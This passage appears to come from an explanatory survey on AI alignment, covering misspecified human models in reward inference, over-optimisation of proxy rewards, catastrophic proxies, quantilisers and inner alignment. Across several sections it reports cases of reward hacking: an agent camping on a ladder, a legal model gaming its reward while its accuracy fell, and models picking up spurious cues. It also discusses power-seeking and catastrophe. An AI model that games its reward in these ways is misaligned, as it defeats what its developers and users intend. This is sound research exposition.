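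When the robot knew what kind of irrationality a person had, that irrationality sometimes helped it learn the person's values. Because Ben occasionally chooses coffee, for example, a machine that knows his β can work out how much he prefers tea.

### Why small errors can matter so much

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct model of people is not guaranteed to lead to a nearly correct reward function. Better models may therefore not be a good solution. In their measure, the distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are close to 0.5, meaning the two are nearly unrelated.

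Using the wrong β for Ben does no harm on this measure, because the machine multiplies all of his rewards by the same number and the order stays the same. In general, when a person departs from the Boltzmann model, the mistake is harmless only if she acts as a Boltzmann chooser would with a slightly different reward function.

Other mistakes can be disastrous however small they are. Suppose the machine uses a discount factor of 0.9 for Ana, but hers is really 0.91. At 0.9, adding the café bonus would change nothing. At 0.91, the 9 points for arriving no longer cancel the later charges, which come to about 10.1 if she stays, leaving −1.1 points. Nothing in her behaviour limits the size of Φ, so the machine could have set it to 10,000 instead of 10. The difference would then be about −1,100, far more than any coffee is worth to her. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever the assumed discount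 factor is wrong, by any amount, the inferred reward function can be nearly unrelated to the true one. They add that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

The same is true of errors about how the world works. Suppose the machine estimates that Ana's coffee maker works 90% of the time. It could add 1,000 points for each success and subtract 9,000 for each failure, and by that estimate the two would cancel on average. If the coffee maker really works 91% of the time, each press of the button gains an average of 100 points.

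Another theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. Suppose Ben prefers tea by 0.02 points, so with β = 1 he picks it 50.5% of the time. If he preferred coffee by the same amount, he would pick tea 49.5% of the time, so an error of one percentage point reverses his inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness. However small the margin of error, some pair of reward functions with almost opposite rankings produces policies within that margin of each other.

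Ben loses very little if the machine gets a preference of 0.02 points wrong, but the machine can't tell from his choices that the preference is that small. If Ben is very erratic, with a β of 0.01, the same 50.5% means that he prefers tea by 2 points.

These results describe the worst case, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, and a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to prevent a guarantee. A reward function that gives Ana 1,000 points when her coffee maker works and takes away 9,000 when it fails is implausible, and a machine that considered only simple or modest reward functions would never infer it. Skalse and Abate agree that such a restriction might avoid some of the problems, but only if the true reward function is among those the machine considers. That is easier to ensure for a route planner than for a machine that must learn everything a person cares about.

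### When better models do lead to better estimates

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked the same question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and gave a more hopeful answer, though their first result was negative. It applies to actions that can vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of observations and any model of the person, there is a possible person who almost matches the model and whose most likely actions are exactly those observed, but whose reward function is very different from the one the machine infers.

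Suppose Ana sets her thermostat to 20.4 degrees. She might behave almost exactly as the model predicts, except for a peculiar attraction to 20.4. This attraction can be limited to a very narrow range of temperatures, so that it hardly changes her overall behaviour but still determines the data the machine learns from. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because someone would have to design the bias to fall exactly on the observed actions.

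They then prove a guarantee for better-behaved cases. It uses a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, called the KL divergence, which is zero when they are the same. If θ is the list of numbers that defines the reward function, then on average:

(error in θ)² ≤ (2 / c) × (divergence between the person and the model)

Halving the model's error therefore halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. The guarantee requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount c as θ changes. Roughly, this means raising the reward for chocolate can never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that this condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

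Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. Suppose the machine predicts that Ben will pick tea 67% of the time, and he picks it 73% of the time. The divergence is about 0.008. If his preference could be as large as 5 points either way, c is less than 0.007, and the bound multiplies the divergence by at least 300. The guarantee would then allow the machine to misjudge his preference by more than 1.5 points, though with plenty of data its real error would be about 0.3 points.

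Hong and colleagues also tested their conclusion in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They used simulated biases and demonstrations from real people. Small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate have two main objections to this work. The first is that it assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. The second is that it measures error by how far apart the numbers in θ are, but two reward functions with very similar numbers can rank options in opposite orders. For example, one could have Ben preferring tea by 0.02 points and the other could have him preferring coffee by 0.02 points. Hong and colleagues accept that some new environments would magnify a small error in the reward, so a machine with nearly the right numbers may still act badly there.

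The two sets of theorems are compatible because a guarantee exists for people who satisfy certain conditions, even though none covers every person and every reward function. Hong and colleagues' experiments are some evidence that people playing simple games satisfy those conditions. Showing the same for someone choosing a career or deciding how to care for a parent would take much more evidence.

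### Learning the errors from data

A machine could try to learn how people err instead of being told. Shah and colleagues tested this in a grid where some squares gave rewards, others gave penalties, and each move had a chance of slipping sideways. They simulated people with five kinds of bias:

- One gave too much weight to immediate rewards and didn't expect to be tempted. It set off for a large reward and stopped at a smaller one on the way.
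- Another had the same weakness but knew it, so it took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation.
- An overconfident one took short paths beside heavy penalties.
- An underconfident one made long detours around penalties it was unlikely to hit.
- A short-sighted one never noticed the largest reward, because it was too far away.

The machine represented the person's planner with a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. If the rewards were known, the machine could adjust the network until the network's policies matched the person's, and once the network was trained, the machine could hold it fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

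Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine can't learn both what a person values and how they plan from behaviour without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because a reward function and its opposite can still fit the same behaviour. In one version of their experiment, they therefore gave the machine the person's reward function for some tasks. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal and initialised the neural network that models the person's planning to match.

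Learning the planner led to better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias did. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this worsened the estimates much more than learning the bias improved them. A machine did better with an exact planner and a slightly wrong theory of human error. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need to combine learning from data with known facts about human biases.

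The main obstacle in this experiment was the quality of a 2019 neural network, so a better one might give a different result. The assumptions are harder to improve. Shah and colleagues say that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. If so, what a machine learned from Clara's errors at chess would be of little use for predicting her errors with cigarettes. Someone must also tell the machine what people want in the practice tasks. That is easy when researchers set the goal, but then the practice tasks would include only cases where nobody disputes what the person is trying to do.

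### People who are still learning

Many apparent errors disappear with practice. Someone who has just subscribed to a film service may watch a dozen genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers, and a machine that treats all these choices as expert ones will misjudge her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell (2026), ask what a machine can infer about such a person when it observes her choices but not how rewarding she found them.

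They consider two assumptions about how she learns. The first is that her average regret (how far she falls short of the best choice) goes to zero. This assumption is weak because it allows any learning method that eventually works.

A machine can then find her best action simply by guessing that it is whatever she did last. Suppose she faces the same decision repeatedly, with rewards between 0 and 1. If her total regret after 10,000 choices is at most 100, the machine's total regret from following its guesses is at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

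But the machine can't learn the rest of her reward function. Suppose Ben orders the same curry every time he visits a restaurant. He has no regret whether curry is the only dish he likes or he likes every dish equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no method can reliably do better, because the average error in the estimated rewards may never shrink. If the restaurant runs out of curry, a machine that has learned only Ben's favourite dish has no basis for choosing another.

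The second assumption is that the person follows the Boltzmann rule using her own estimates of the rewards, and that those estimates become accurate over time. She never settles on one option, so how often she picks each one shows what it is worth to her. The machine can count her choices and apply the rule in reverse.

Suppose Ben tries jazz, folk and opera equally often for his first 300 songs, then picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With β = 1, his true preference for jazz over folk is 0.69 points, and for folk over opera 1.10. After 3,000 songs, the machine estimates these as 0.64 and 0.90. After 30,000, it estimates 0.69 and 1.08, because his first 300 songs are now only 1% of the total. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks as choices accumulate if the person has tried every option and doesn't pick any of them too rarely. They prove a similar result for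 decisions that affect later ones.

So a machine can learn more about someone who keeps making mistakes of a known kind than about someone who stops making them. That is reassuring only if people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that following it perfectly requires perfect estimates of the rewards, which people with limited time and attention don't have. They leave more realistic learners for future work.

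### Mistaking means for ends

Misspecification also affects the comparisons that developers use to train language models. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, the usual formula assumes that they judge each clip by the total reward within it. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how damaging this mismatch can be. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

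The main example has three states, which we can describe as Ana's attempts to see her favourite band. On an ordinary day, worth 0 points, she can look for tickets, and there is a 1% chance that they are on sale. If they are, she spends the next day in a queue, which is worth −1 point. The day after that, she can go to the concert, worth 20 points, and then her days are ordinary again. She can also stay in the queue as long as she likes by letting other people go ahead.

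Suppose an assistant plans her days using the right reward for everything except a day in the queue, which it scores as +1 instead of −1. The table shows her average score per day.

| Plan | True score | Score according to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Never look for tickets | 0 | 0 |
| Look for tickets, queue and go to the concert | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Look for tickets, then queue for ever | −1 | 1 |

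The assistant keeps Ana in the queue forever, which is the worst possible plan. It correctly values the concert at 20 times a day in the queue. But after a concert, Ana returns to ordinary life and waits about 100 days for more tickets, while she can queue every day.

An assistant could easily learn this mistake from Ana's own choices. Suppose researchers show her pairs of one-step clips. Both clips in a pair begin on the same ordinary day, but one ends in the queue and the other ends on another ordinary day. She prefers the clip that ends in the queue, because the queue leads to a concert. Marklund and colleagues prove that when clips are this short and people judge them by what they expect to follow, the standard method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. Here, it would learn that the queue is worth 18.6 points more than an ordinary day and the concert 19.8 points more.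 An assistant that maximised those numbers would also leave her in the queue.

A much smaller confusion has the same effect. If the learned reward is a weighted average of true reward and value, Ana ends up in the queue forever once the weight on value reaches just over 6%. Longer clips would reduce the confusion, because they contain more of the real rewards, but Marklund and colleagues don't expect them to eliminate it.

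Reward shaping can harmlessly add a bonus for useful steps because it subtracts the bonus when Ana leaves the queue. A reward function that wrongly treats queueing as an end in itself gives her the bonus for each day in the queue, and she keeps it after she leaves.

Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained a program to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function rewarded being close to success. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. A therapist trained on comparisons of session transcripts might repeatedly collect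 the reward for the first minute without curing anyone.

The result about short clips holds in other environments too, but the theorems showing that the worst plan wins cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the real goal is hard to reach frequently but an unpleasant step towards it is easy to repeat. They admit that their definition of confusing reward with value is probably too strict to fit real systems exactly. Still, the example is more worrying than a worst case built from enormous rewards and penalties, because people do judge actions by where they lead, so this error is likely to be common.

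It may also be one of the easier errors to correct. A machine could ask Ana whether she would still queue if the band had cancelled. Like watching her in two environments, this separates what she enjoys from what she does for the sake of something else. De Font-Reaulx's proposal to represent ends and means separately would give the machine a way to use her answer.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

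Optimists and pessimists can both accept all of these theorems. They disagree about whether real people's errors fit the assumptions that make values recoverable, and experiments could test that.

Researchers could pay people to pursue known goals, infer those goals using models of human error that range from crude to very accurate, and then test how well a machine acting on the inferred goals serves the real ones in new environments. If the machine did steadily better as the models became more accurate, this would support Hong and colleagues. If some models predicted behaviour almost perfectly and still led the machine to do great harm, Skalse and Abate's worst cases would be a practical problem. The test should use many environments, because important errors might not show up in just one.

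A machine could also check some of its assumptions without knowing the right answer. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for cases where no reward function fits a person's behaviour in both of two environments. In such a case, either the model of how she chooses is wrong or her values have changed. A good fit would be weaker evidence, since the wrong discount factor for Ana's sister also fitted perfectly. Researchers could make the test stricter by adding more environments, and by learning people's biases in one kind of task and using what they learn to infer goals in another.

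None of these experiments would settle what Clara wants when she lights a cigarette, because researchers can't assign her a value for her own health and then check whether a machine infers it. But they could give several machines different, reasonable assumptions about how she errs. If all the machines helped her quit, it would matter less which assumption was correct. If some helped her quit and others bought her cigarettes, watching her longer might not show which were right, and someone would have to decide which to trust.

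## What happens when nearly correct values are optimised hard

A machine's estimate of what people value will always contain some error, because its model of human choice is only approximate. How much a small error matters depends largely on how hard the machine optimises. Suppose a machine has Ana's tastes right except that it slightly overrates sweetness. If it picks from the six drinks on a café menu, she gets one that is a little too sweet. If it can make any drink that chemistry allows, the one it rates highest might be undrinkable syrup.

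An estimate like this is a *proxy*, a stand-in that matches human values in some cases but not in others. *Over-optimisation* means continuing to raise the proxy after the real value has started to fall.

### The claim that value is fragile

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that losing just one part of it could make the future worthless. Carlsmith discusses this claim in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Each of Yudkowsky's examples describes a future with one thing missing. Without boredom, the best future might be a single excellent experience repeated forever. Without a wish for contact with reality, people might live inside machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, a civilisation might flourish with nobody to experience it.

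The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is extremal Goodhart, named after Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. A slightly wrong measure and the right one mostly agree about familiar options, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger set, where they may disagree. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure may then be no better, by the right measure, than one picked at random. A random option would probably be worthless to people, because most possible arrangements of matter are. Carlsmith points out that the argument still needs an account of when and why the two measures disagree.

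### Omitting something people care about

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people care about several attributes and always prefer more of each. Limited resources prevent all of the attributes from rising together. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of them and keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each:

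| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first because revenue and engagement start out low. It then keeps increasing them past the best point, until it has used up everything the proxy omits.

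Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as we like under two conditions. The first is that every sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable. This is usually true if each attribute matters less, or becomes harder to increase, the more of it there is. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, every incomplete proxy eventually does harm, whichever attributes the designer chose and whatever route the robot takes.

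The theorem applies to proxies that leave out an attribute. A reward function inferred from behaviour is more likely to include every attribute but get some of the weights wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Cross and colleagues, examines this case using a system that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it overvalues the number of meals, its best plan may be to serve as many as possible and satisfy nobody. The system will always reach a point where one attribute can't improve without another getting worse. But optimising some proxy that values every attribute can lead to any such point, including the one people like least.

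### A single wrong score

Cross and colleagues also study a world with a finite number of possible states. They define an *optimiser* as anything that takes a value function, some starting probabilities for the states and a level of power k, and returns new probabilities that meet these conditions:

- With zero power, the probabilities stay the same.
- More power never lowers the average score on the value function.
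- As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states with scores close to the highest possible.
- The average score approaches the highest possible score.

The last two conditions are equivalent when scores have upper and lower limits. A proxy is *catastrophic* if every optimiser that pursues it, whatever the starting probabilities, eventually lowers the average human value to the minimum in that world.

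Now suppose that human values run from 0 to 1, that people value some states more than others, and that no state is perfect, so none scores 1. Training guarantees that the proxy differs from human values in at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which means the guarantee allows at least one wrong score. They construct such a proxy by copying the human values and changing the worst state's score to 1.

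They illustrate this with a machine that controls two railway switches. Two trains are approaching a junction, and each can go straight or turn. Turning slows a train down, and if both turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

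The proxy is right about three states out of four, but a machine that maximises it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there are more than a million states. Training would then have to guarantee an error rate below one in a million to rule out every catastrophic proxy.

The error limit can be looser if people consider some states perfect. If people's values also take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy must get every perfect state and at least one other state wrong. In a continuous world, however, Cross and colleagues find that no error limit above zero is strict enough, because a proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still have a very narrow spike at the worst point.

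The harm may not appear at first. One of their optimisers multiplies each state's starting probability by exp(k × score), where k is the optimiser's power, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a crash has a starting probability of 1% and the other three states have 33% each. The average human value starts at 0.66. At k = 10 it rises to 0.81, because the optimiser mostly moves probability towards letting both trains go straight. It falls to 0.73 at k = 20 and to 0.16 at k = 50, where the chance of a crash is 82%. Tests at low power would therefore suggest that giving the optimiser more power makes it better.

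RLHF follows the same formula, with k equal to 1 divided by the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a weaker penalty means harder optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A slightly wrong reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the first two answers, which are common, in the right order, so it looks useful until training favours the third, which is rare and the least acceptable.

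### How likely a catastrophic proxy is

The railway theorem shows that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their spike is not a natural kind of error. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce. They suggest giving simpler proxies a higher probability, but what counts as simple depends on the choice of programming language, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann.

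Suppose the railway machine mistakenly gives a random score between 0 and 1 to one state, chosen at random. It will crash the trains only if that state is the crash and the score is above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5%. Now suppose there are a million states and the machine gives random scores to 1% of them. About 10,000 states then have wrong scores, and about 1,000 of those scores are above 0.9. The machine will almost certainly choose one of these high-scoring states, so it ends up in what is effectively a random state. How likely this is to be a disaster depends on how many of the states are disasters. This is a simple version of the extremal Goodhart argument, and it assumes that the errors are unrelated to how good each state really is.

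Real errors may not be like that. Carlsmith cites a reply from Katja Grace, who says we could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks wrong, but programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. This is a good reason to doubt that learned values will be missing something as basic as boredom. However, those programs produce typical faces rather than searching for the picture that scores highest on some test of being a face, and such a search could find errors that typical pictures never reveal.

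In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of machines exploiting flawed rewards have been harmless and that designers could usually fix them. They expect this to change as machines become more capable. They compare an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there, useless but safe, with a superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal and may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They count an outcome as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

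Marklund and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed goal defined by outcomes leads a sufficiently capable machine below that threshold. To prevent this, designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. This claim is stronger than the railway theorem because it concerns what tends to happen, not just what could. It depends on the real world resembling their model, in which nearly every outcome is worth close to nothing.

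### What happens to real reward models

The best-known study measuring over-optimisation in language models is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They couldn't ask people to judge every answer, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold model's score for its answers first rose and later fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the initial rise as proportional to the square root of K, a measure of how far the optimised model has moved from the original.

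Aouad and colleagues asked how the best achievable result depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their theory gives roughly:

best gain ∝ √(the smaller of K and log M)

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm of M did about as well. With either formula, extra data improves the results only slightly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons requires a trillion comparisons. Developers who optimise harder than their data can support risk making the results worse.

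More recent training runs show the same divergence. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a weaker model to grade the answers against checklists. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model grade answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the score given by the stronger model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by the weaker model kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger model's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The stronger model can also be wrong, but a constant bias couldn't make its score fall while the other rose.

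Quality doesn't always improve before it declines. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had answered incorrectly before.

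*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that over-optimisation recurs across training methods and model sizes. But it isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the best-scoring answer does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, true quality under optimisation can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

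These measurements support the view that a proxy good enough to start training with may not be good enough to optimise for long. But the medical model's answers were only somewhat worse than at its peak, so the measurements don't show that optimising a proxy destroys all value. Anyone who compared the two versions could also use the earlier one.

### Ordinary errors and differences between people

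*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes why sceptics are unconvinced that misalignment would lead to catastrophe. A machine is usually called misaligned if it has any goal that people didn't intend or want. To conclude that it would take power from people, we need the much stronger claim that it gives far too little weight to their losing power. A machine that overrates sweetness but correctly rates human loss of control as terrible would probably leave Ana free to complain about her drink. This objection is reasonable, but designers would need to know that the machine's errors are harmless.

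People's values also differ from one another's, and we don't usually consider this a catastrophe. Carlsmith uses this to question what the fragility argument proves. As he states it, the argument applies to any difference in values, including differences between people. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness would each, if all-powerful, fill the universe with something the other thought nearly worthless. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily accept the experience machines that Yudkowsky counts as a disaster. If the argument held without qualification, nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after a book had slightly changed their mind.

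Carlsmith thinks many people would use absolute power much better than a machine that only wanted paperclips, and that studying why could show which differences in values matter. But he doesn't conclude that machines with slightly wrong values are safe. People have mostly lived together without having to find out what any of them would do with such power, because laws, competition and other people's strength limit what each of them can do. On this view, much of the danger comes from letting any one agent optimise the whole world, whatever its values.

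Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from this. Many competing machines would limit one another, but people would probably still fare badly if they had no power and none of the machines cared about them. A commenter on his essay replied that population growth also fills the world with agents who have different values, and it doesn't seem to make anyone's life worse. That comparison works best for agents who are about as powerful as we are and need our cooperation.

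### Limiting how hard a machine optimises

If over-optimisation causes the harm, one answer is to optimise less. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, limiting a machine's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. But the right amount is hard to find when true value can't be measured.

A *quantiliser*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses from the best fraction q of actions instead of taking the single best one. It needs a baseline, such as the actions a person might take. Suppose the railway machine uses the starting probabilities from before, with a 1% chance of a crash and 33% for each of the other states. It ranks the states by the faulty proxy and chooses at random from the top q of the baseline probability:

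| q | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the baseline) | 1% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.82 |
| 34% | 3% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.00 |

Moderate selection helps a great deal, even though the crash scores highest on the proxy. A quantiliser can make any outcome at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline, however wrong the proxy is. If a disaster has a baseline probability of one in a million, a quantiliser with q = 1% can raise that probability to at most one in 10,000.

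This protection requires a baseline that is already fairly safe. Small risks also add up, since a 2% chance of a crash in each of 100 independent decisions means an 87% chance of at least one crash. And if only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser needs a q of around one in a billion to have a good chance of choosing it. The limit on risk is then a billion times the baseline risk, which is too high to offer any protection. Quantilisers are therefore better suited to doing ordinary work well than to achieving things people never have.

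Changing the proxy as the machine works is another way to limit the damage. In the content example, a unit of resources spent on revenue at the start adds seven times as much value as a unit spent on diversity, so it makes sense to raise revenue first. When all four scores reach 5, no attribute is a better use of resources than another, and the designers should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy that always consists of the attributes that currently matter most improves things, as long as the machine works slowly enough for people to keep up and doesn't waste resources. People must also be able to tell which attributes matter most, and the machine must let them change its goal.

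Yang and colleagues tried the simpler method of ignoring a random part of each checklist at every training step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying any one item. This makes the proxy harder to exploit but doesn't make it correct. With about half the items removed, the average science score late in training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% without the change. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

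### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Some errors arise because a machine applies a reward function to situations its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a machine should treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wants in the settings she had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly, and prefers it to travel on dirt rather than grass. She tests it where there is only grass and dirt. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, so if it takes the function literally, it may drive straight through.

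The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that work well in testing:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the stated one. Whether Alice hates lava or doesn't mind it, the same stated reward would have worked equally well on grass and dirt. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her choice, and should stay as uncertain about it as it was at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot can approximate this calculation by treating its own behaviour in the test setting as human demonstrations and applying maximum entropy IRL.

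The robot can be uncertain about the value of lava and still cross it. Suppose it loses 1 point for each step, the route across one square of lava takes 5 steps, and the route around it takes 9. The robot thinks crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The direct route then scores −5 on average and the detour −9, so a robot that maximises its average score will cross. If it compares the worst cases instead, the direct route scores −15 and the detour still scores −9, so it goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine their method with cautious planning, and report that the combination did substantially better in simulated grids than taking the stated reward literally.

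Their robot could also handle a new setting in which two sensors gave conflicting readings, although in testing they had always identified the same squares as targets. There, one sensor identified some squares as targets and the other identified them as grass. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious one went to a square that both sensors identified as a target.

The same idea could apply to values inferred from behaviour. If a machine has only seen Ana choose between familiar drinks, its estimate of her tastes is evidence about similar drinks, and it should be wary of using that estimate to invent a syrup. But a machine that avoids everything unfamiliar can't do much that is new. Caution also helps only if the machine can tell that a situation is unfamiliar. And if Alice's tests had included lava and she hadn't noticed the damage it did, the method would treat her stated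 reward as evidence that lava was fine.

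## Whether a system that knows human values acts on them

Suppose a machine has overcome all these difficulties and has an accurate picture of what Ana values. It may still not act on it.

We can say that a machine *knows* what Ana values if it answers questions about her values correctly. It *acts on* that knowledge if it does what would best serve her values as it understands them, and would do something else if that would serve them better. The café's pricing software knew something about Ana's values, since it predicted when she would want a coffee, but it didn't act on that knowledge in this sense because it used the predictions only to charge her more.

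### How training can leave knowledge unused

Developers try to close this gap by training the machine to score well on a reward function that represents what people value. But the reward function stays outside the machine, and training produces a policy that can earn high scores for many reasons besides pursuing the reward. Researchers call choosing the right reward *outer alignment*, and getting the machine to pursue it *inner alignment*.

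A small example shows how the second can fail when the first has succeeded. Suppose a robot uses two cues to decide whether to bring Ana a coffee. The cue x is +1 if she will still be glad of the coffee tomorrow and −1 if she won't. The cue y is +3 if she is about to thank the robot and −3 if she isn't. We make y larger because thanks are easy to detect. The robot weighs the cues like this:

log-odds of bringing the coffee = a × x + b × y

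Both weights start at zero. The reward is perfect, because it depends only on whether Ana is glad the next day. But she happens to thank the robot in exactly the training cases where she is glad the next day. Standard training methods change each weight in proportion to the size of its cue, so b grows three times as fast as a. By the time the log-odds of the right choice reach 4, a is 0.4 and b is 1.2, and the robot chooses correctly 98% of the time.

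Then Ana asks for a late coffee, which she will thank the robot for but regret at three in the morning. The log-odds are now −0.4 + 3.6 = 3.2, so the robot brings it 96% of the time. The robot's estimate of how she will feel tomorrow is still correct and can still be read from x, but it has very little influence on what the robot does.

Real networks are far more complicated, but they can fail in the same way. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a study by Zech and colleagues of models that learned to identify pneumonia from chest scans. The models partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The developers wanted the models to detect pneumonia and trained them to do that, but much of the models' score came from recognising the hospital.

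Rogero also describes a case that OpenAI explained in April 2026. The company had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it began mentioning goblins. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train newer models, and several of those learned to do the same from the answers, even though the answers didn't contain the reward function.

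The obvious remedy is to train on cases in which the cues disagree. If the robot's training had included enough coffees that Ana welcomed but later regretted, the weight on x would have grown and the weight on y would have shrunk. But someone has to find those cases and score them correctly, which is easy for late coffees but hard when the bad outcome also looks good to the person scoring them.

### What Barnett argued

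In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make people more optimistic about alignment. His argument was mainly about people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. People often misreport it, so it helps to separate three things a developer might want:

- an AI that understands what people value;
- a function that people can consult, which says how good or bad an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would;
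- an AI that cares about what people value.

Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected the second item to be hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to providing it, since developers could describe an outcome to the model and ask it to judge it. He said explicitly that MIRI hadn't expected AI to misunderstand people, and that it had always thought the third item would be hard.

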